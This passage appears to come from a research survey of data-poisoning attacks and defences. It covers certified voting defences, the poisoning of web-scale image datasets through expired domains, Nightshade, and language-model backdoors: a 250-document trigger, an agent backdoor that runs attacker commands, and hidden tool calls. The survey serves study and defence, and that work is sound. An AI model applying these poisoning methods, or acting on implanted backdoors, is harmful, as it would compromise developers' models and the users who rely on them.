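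Levine and Feizi tested a related method against changed labels. They trained one feature extractor on all the CIFAR-10 images without labels, then trained a linear classifier on each labelled part of the data. With 1,000 parts of about 50 labels each, the classifiers' vote was 89% accurate. Predictions for at least half of the test images were certified against 392 flipped labels, compared with 175 for the 2020 smoothing method.

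That guarantee covers only changed labels, because altering an image could change the shared extractor and so every vote. If the extractor came from separate, trustworthy data, the same kind of vote would also protect against added and altered images. Levine and Feizi did not test this version, but the accuracy of their small classifiers suggests it could certify predictions against far more poisons than training each network from scratch.

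A poisoned extractor removes this protection. Suppose 200 final layers share an extractor that an attacker has corrupted to give a target image of a fish the features of a dog. All 200 may vote for dog, which would certify the prediction against about 100 poisons in the new data. The proof is still correct because it treats the extractor as fixed, but it certifies the attacker's label. To cover the pretraining data, the developer would have to split that too and train a separate extractor on each part, which would be expensive and probably less accurate.

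### Certified budgets and attack budgets

For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the certificates cover far fewer poisons than attackers use in experiments. Finite aggregation certifies about half of the test images against ten added poisons or five altered images, since each altered image counts as two changes. The standard gradient-matching test alters 500 images, or 1,000 changes. To certify even one prediction against that many, the training set would have to be split into at least 2,000 parts of about 25 images each, and the networks trained on them would all have to vote the same way. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 66% of attacks on the more vulnerable dogs succeeded with 50 altered images, which is still 100 changes.

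The gap between the number of changes a proof covers and the number of poisons an attack uses is smaller for digits. Levine and Feizi split the MNIST training set into 3,000 parts and certified half of the test images against 509 changes to that set, with an accuracy of 93%. Kwon and colleagues used 2,500 poisons to attack a single class.

A certified budget is a guaranteed minimum, and the vote may withstand many more poisons. If an attacker added 500 poisons to CIFAR-10 and the training set were split into 50 parts, each part would receive about ten poisons among 1,000 images. To change the result, the attacker would have to mislead enough networks, each trained on different images, to overturn the majority.

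If the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues is true, proving robustness to many more poisoned samples would mainly require models that need less training data, such as a final layer trained on top of a trustworthy pretrained feature extractor.

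## Evidence from web-scale data, incidents and practitioners

The experiments described so far start with poisons already in the training set. An attacker who relies on web data must first get the poisons into the dataset, where hundreds of millions of clean examples may outnumber them. Studies at this scale show that a few poisons can be enough for some attacks. They also show that an attacker could have altered public datasets cheaply, though there is much less evidence that anyone has done so.

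### Three poisons among three million images

CLIP and similar models have one encoder for images and another for captions, trained together to produce similar vectors for an image and its matching caption. A developer can then classify an image by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" (zero-shot classification), or freeze the image encoder and train a final layer on its features.

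In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked both uses. They added copies of the target image to the training data, each with a different caption describing the class they wanted. The captions have to vary because the model could fit a single false caption by moving the caption's vector instead of the image's. The poisons are not clean-label, but nobody checks the captions in such collections by hand.

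With three poisons among 3 million pairs, the attack succeeded 40% of the time in zero-shot classification with 1,000 possible classes. With 15 poisons among 15 million pairs, it succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset is not much harder to poison. However, these two results do not show that a fixed number of poisons is enough, because the attack on the larger dataset used five times as many and succeeded half as often. Each rate comes from 32 models and has a standard error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the difference in success rates.

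Their backdoor experiments are better evidence that the number of poisons needed stays fixed as the dataset grows. With 300 poisons, the backdoor stayed about equally strong across datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, but with 75 it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million pairs. To save computing time, they measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the model's vectors became for different images carrying the trigger, instead of by the attack success rate.

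The poisoning also affects transfer learning. When Carlini and Terzis trained a final layer on the poisoned encoder's features for 50,000 ImageNet images, that layer misclassified the target whenever the zero-shot classifier did. Unlike in the dog-and-fish experiment, the attacker did not alter the final layer's training data, so filtering that data would not have helped.

### What it costs to alter a public dataset

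Many image collections are too large to distribute as files, or raise copyright and privacy problems, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images. An image may have changed since the maintainers compiled the list. If a website's domain name has expired, someone else can buy it and choose what its addresses return.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of each dataset an attacker could control this way. They estimate that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of every dataset they studied. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. The shares are minimums, and the last column is each share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

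| Dataset | Released | Images | Share for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 600 |

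Older datasets tend to have a larger share of images for sale because more of the domains hosting them have expired. But an attacker can buy control of far more images in the largest datasets, which may make those datasets easier to attack if the number of poisons matters more than their share.

An attacker who buys a website still cannot change the captions on the published list. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for images whose captions already named a class they wanted, and whose websites would cost no more than $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack put the target into the wrong class 60% of the time, though this figure is rough because it comes from one trained model and ten classes. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90%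 of the time.

Datasets built from snapshots of publicly edited websites have a different weakness, because a snapshot can include a malicious edit that moderators later remove. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot, although they expect edit limits and account bans to make the real figure lower. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) extend this work to public discussion pages across the web. They also estimate how much planted text remains after crawling and cleaning, a step that earlier studies had mostly ignored. They conclude that such attacks are feasible, but they studied text for language models.

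The main fix for changed images is an integrity check. The maintainer publishes a hash of each original image, and the developer discards any download whose hash differs. This stops the attack completely for images that were clean when the maintainer computed the hashes, but it also discards images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original hashes. A strict check would have removed about 60% of the images still available. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poison that passes them.

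### About 250 documents, regardless of model size

The best-known evidence that the number of poisons matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, as is usual. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

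The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about equally strong. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

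These are backdoors in text models, so they do not show that 250 images would make a classifier mislabel an unaltered photograph. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to stop the model from producing gibberish after it. The one-poison theorems for linear models depend on a similar gap in the clean data. In an attack on an ordinary image or a whole class, many clean images resemble the ones the attacker wants misclassified, and they counteract the poisons.

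*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. It also used a more complex behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs a command chosen by the attacker. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and then trained the models further on clean data, and the backdoor survived. With a trigger that could occur in ordinary use, it worked on 93% of test prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters and 13% for one with 600 million. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so these rates are higher than the chance of success on a single attempt.

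The attack was much less effective with far fewer poisons. In a single run with a rarer trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents worked on only 1.4% of prompts, although this was ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment. This result supports the warning in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) against assuming that 250 documents could implant complex behaviour in the largest current models.

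Two fine-tuning studies from 2026 also found that the number of poisons needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026), which trained hidden tool calls into a 4-billion-parameter model in 161 runs, found no reliable backdoor with fewer than 750 poisons, even when they made up 49% of the data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) needed far fewer poisons when training a small set of added weights, and a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. It used one to four runs per setting.

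| Study | Training stage | Poisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Initial training, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100 | No working backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues | Same | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | Initial training, 4 billion parameters, then clean training | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4% of prompts (one run) |
| Hu and colleagues | Same | About 500,000 | Worked on 20% of prompts (one run) |
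| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | Fewer than 750 | Never reached 90% success |
| *SilentCall* | Same | About 1,000 or more | Often reached 90% success |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Fine-tuning added weights, 7 billion parameters | 35 | 98% success (one run) |

The number of poisons can therefore stay roughly constant as the clean data grows, but it differs greatly between behaviours and training methods.

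Attacks without a trigger may follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned text worsens a language model's predictions on clean text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training text, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

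$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it trains. If $a$ were 1.5, for example, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage by a factor of about 32. On this formula, a fixed number of poisons would do less and less damage as the dataset grew. The experiments do not establish this directly, because each comparison used the same total amount of text, so the number of poisons and their share rose together.

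### Corrupting one concept in an image generator

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is the closest large-scale counterpart to an attack on a chosen class, but it targets models that generate images from text. It is designed to corrupt a single concept, so that a request for a dog, for example, produces a cat. Like a class-level attack, it has to work on requests the attacker has never seen, and the user does not need to include a trigger.

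The simplest version pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Corrupting the concept took 500 to 1,000 such pairs. Nightshade instead starts with pictures that match their captions and alters them slightly, so that a dog still looks like a dog to a person but has features closer to a cat's. This resembles feature collision. Shan and colleagues also chose poisons that push the model in a consistent direction, because ordinary images of a concept vary so much that their effects partly cancel out. With 50 of these poisons, the SDXL image generator was likely to draw a cow when asked for a car.

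Shan and colleagues attribute the small numbers of poisons to "concept sparsity". In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts each appear in less than 0.04% of the captions. But 0.04% of 600 million is 240,000 images, and "dog", at about 0.1%, would have about 600,000. Even 1,000 poisons are a tiny fraction of those counts, whereas the experiments on chosen classes in classifiers often needed poisons equal to a large share of the class.

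The way developers train image generators probably explains much of this difference. Training from scratch is expensive, so they often update an existing model on newly collected images. Shan and colleagues tested both approaches. An attack on an already trained model such as SDXL works through an update, where only the clean images in the new data directly counteract the poisons. Zhao and Lao's attacks on a chosen class in a classifier had the same advantage.

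Nightshade also damages related concepts. Poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons and pictures in the style of a fantasy artist. When 250 concepts were poisoned, SDXL could no longer produce meaningful images of anything. This spread is a drawback for an attacker who wants to corrupt only one concept, but it suits the purpose Shan and colleagues propose for the tool, which is to deter companies from collecting artists' work without permission. Some people may therefore have a reason to publish poisoned images openly.

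### Searching for real attacks

To see whether anyone had already used lapsed websites to poison a dataset, Carlini and colleagues searched for websites that had changed hands and now returned different images. Among the Conceptual Captions websites hosting more than ten images, they found one that returned visibly different images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They also compared the original LAION-400M data with two later downloads and found no attack.

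This search could have missed attacks. About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed by the second of those downloads, too many to inspect, so the researchers examined a sample of a few thousand websites. They compared images by their CLIP features, which an attacker could deliberately keep almost unchanged. The search also could not find poisons that were online before the maintainers compiled the list, or that a website's original owner had added.

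Incident records cover a wider range of systems. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists data poisoning among eleven major types of attack and matches it to entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. An ATLAS entry shows that a technique is possible, but not how often attackers use it.

Some of the best-known cases are clearer than others:

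- **Gmail's spam filter.** Elie Bursztein, then a security researcher at Google, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead the filter by marking spam as legitimate. These were deliberate attempts at label flipping.
- **Malware samples.** In a 2020 case recorded in MITRE ATLAS, someone uploaded many altered copies of a ransomware program to a site that security companies use to share samples. Some copies could not run, but security products still identified them as ransomware. The data was contaminated, but the uploader's purpose is unclear.
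- **Microsoft's Tay.** Microsoft withdrew this chatbot within a day of its launch in 2016, after users got it to post abusive messages. MITRE ATLAS lists the case as poisoning, but Tay also repeated text on request, so some of the messages may not reflect anything it had learned.
- **Pro-Russian websites.** NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots often repeated false claims from a large network of such sites. Chatbots that search the web could have found the claims while answering, so this is not proof of poisoned training data.

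None of these cases involved a clean-label attack on an image classifier. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may seldom recognise them. If each attack had a 1% chance of being noticed and reported, the probability that 50 attacks would all go unreported would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. For 300 attacks, it would be about 5%. Such a low chance of being reported is plausible for an attack on one target image, but less plausible for one that damages a whole class.

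### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations. More organisations chose poisoning than any other attack as the one that would affect them most. Twenty-five of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. These answers show what organisations worried about, not how often attacks happen, and they predate the widespread use of generative models.

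In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered and attacks that worried them. Such answers can reveal attacks missing from public databases, but only if the victims noticed them. Companies may also be reluctant to admit an attack, and people interested in security may be more likely to take part.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about how they use AI and compared the answers with the assumptions made in research on six kinds of attack. They found that all six could apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more information than a real one would. Many of the experiments on target images have this limitation.

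FaceScrub and PubFig, two collections of face images, already included hashes when Carlini and colleagues studied them. Only one of the six most popular download programs for each collection could check the hashes, and the PubFig program did so only if the user ran a separate script. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six larger datasets added hashes, and the most widely used download program added an option to check them. Three datasets released after the warning became public did not include hashes.
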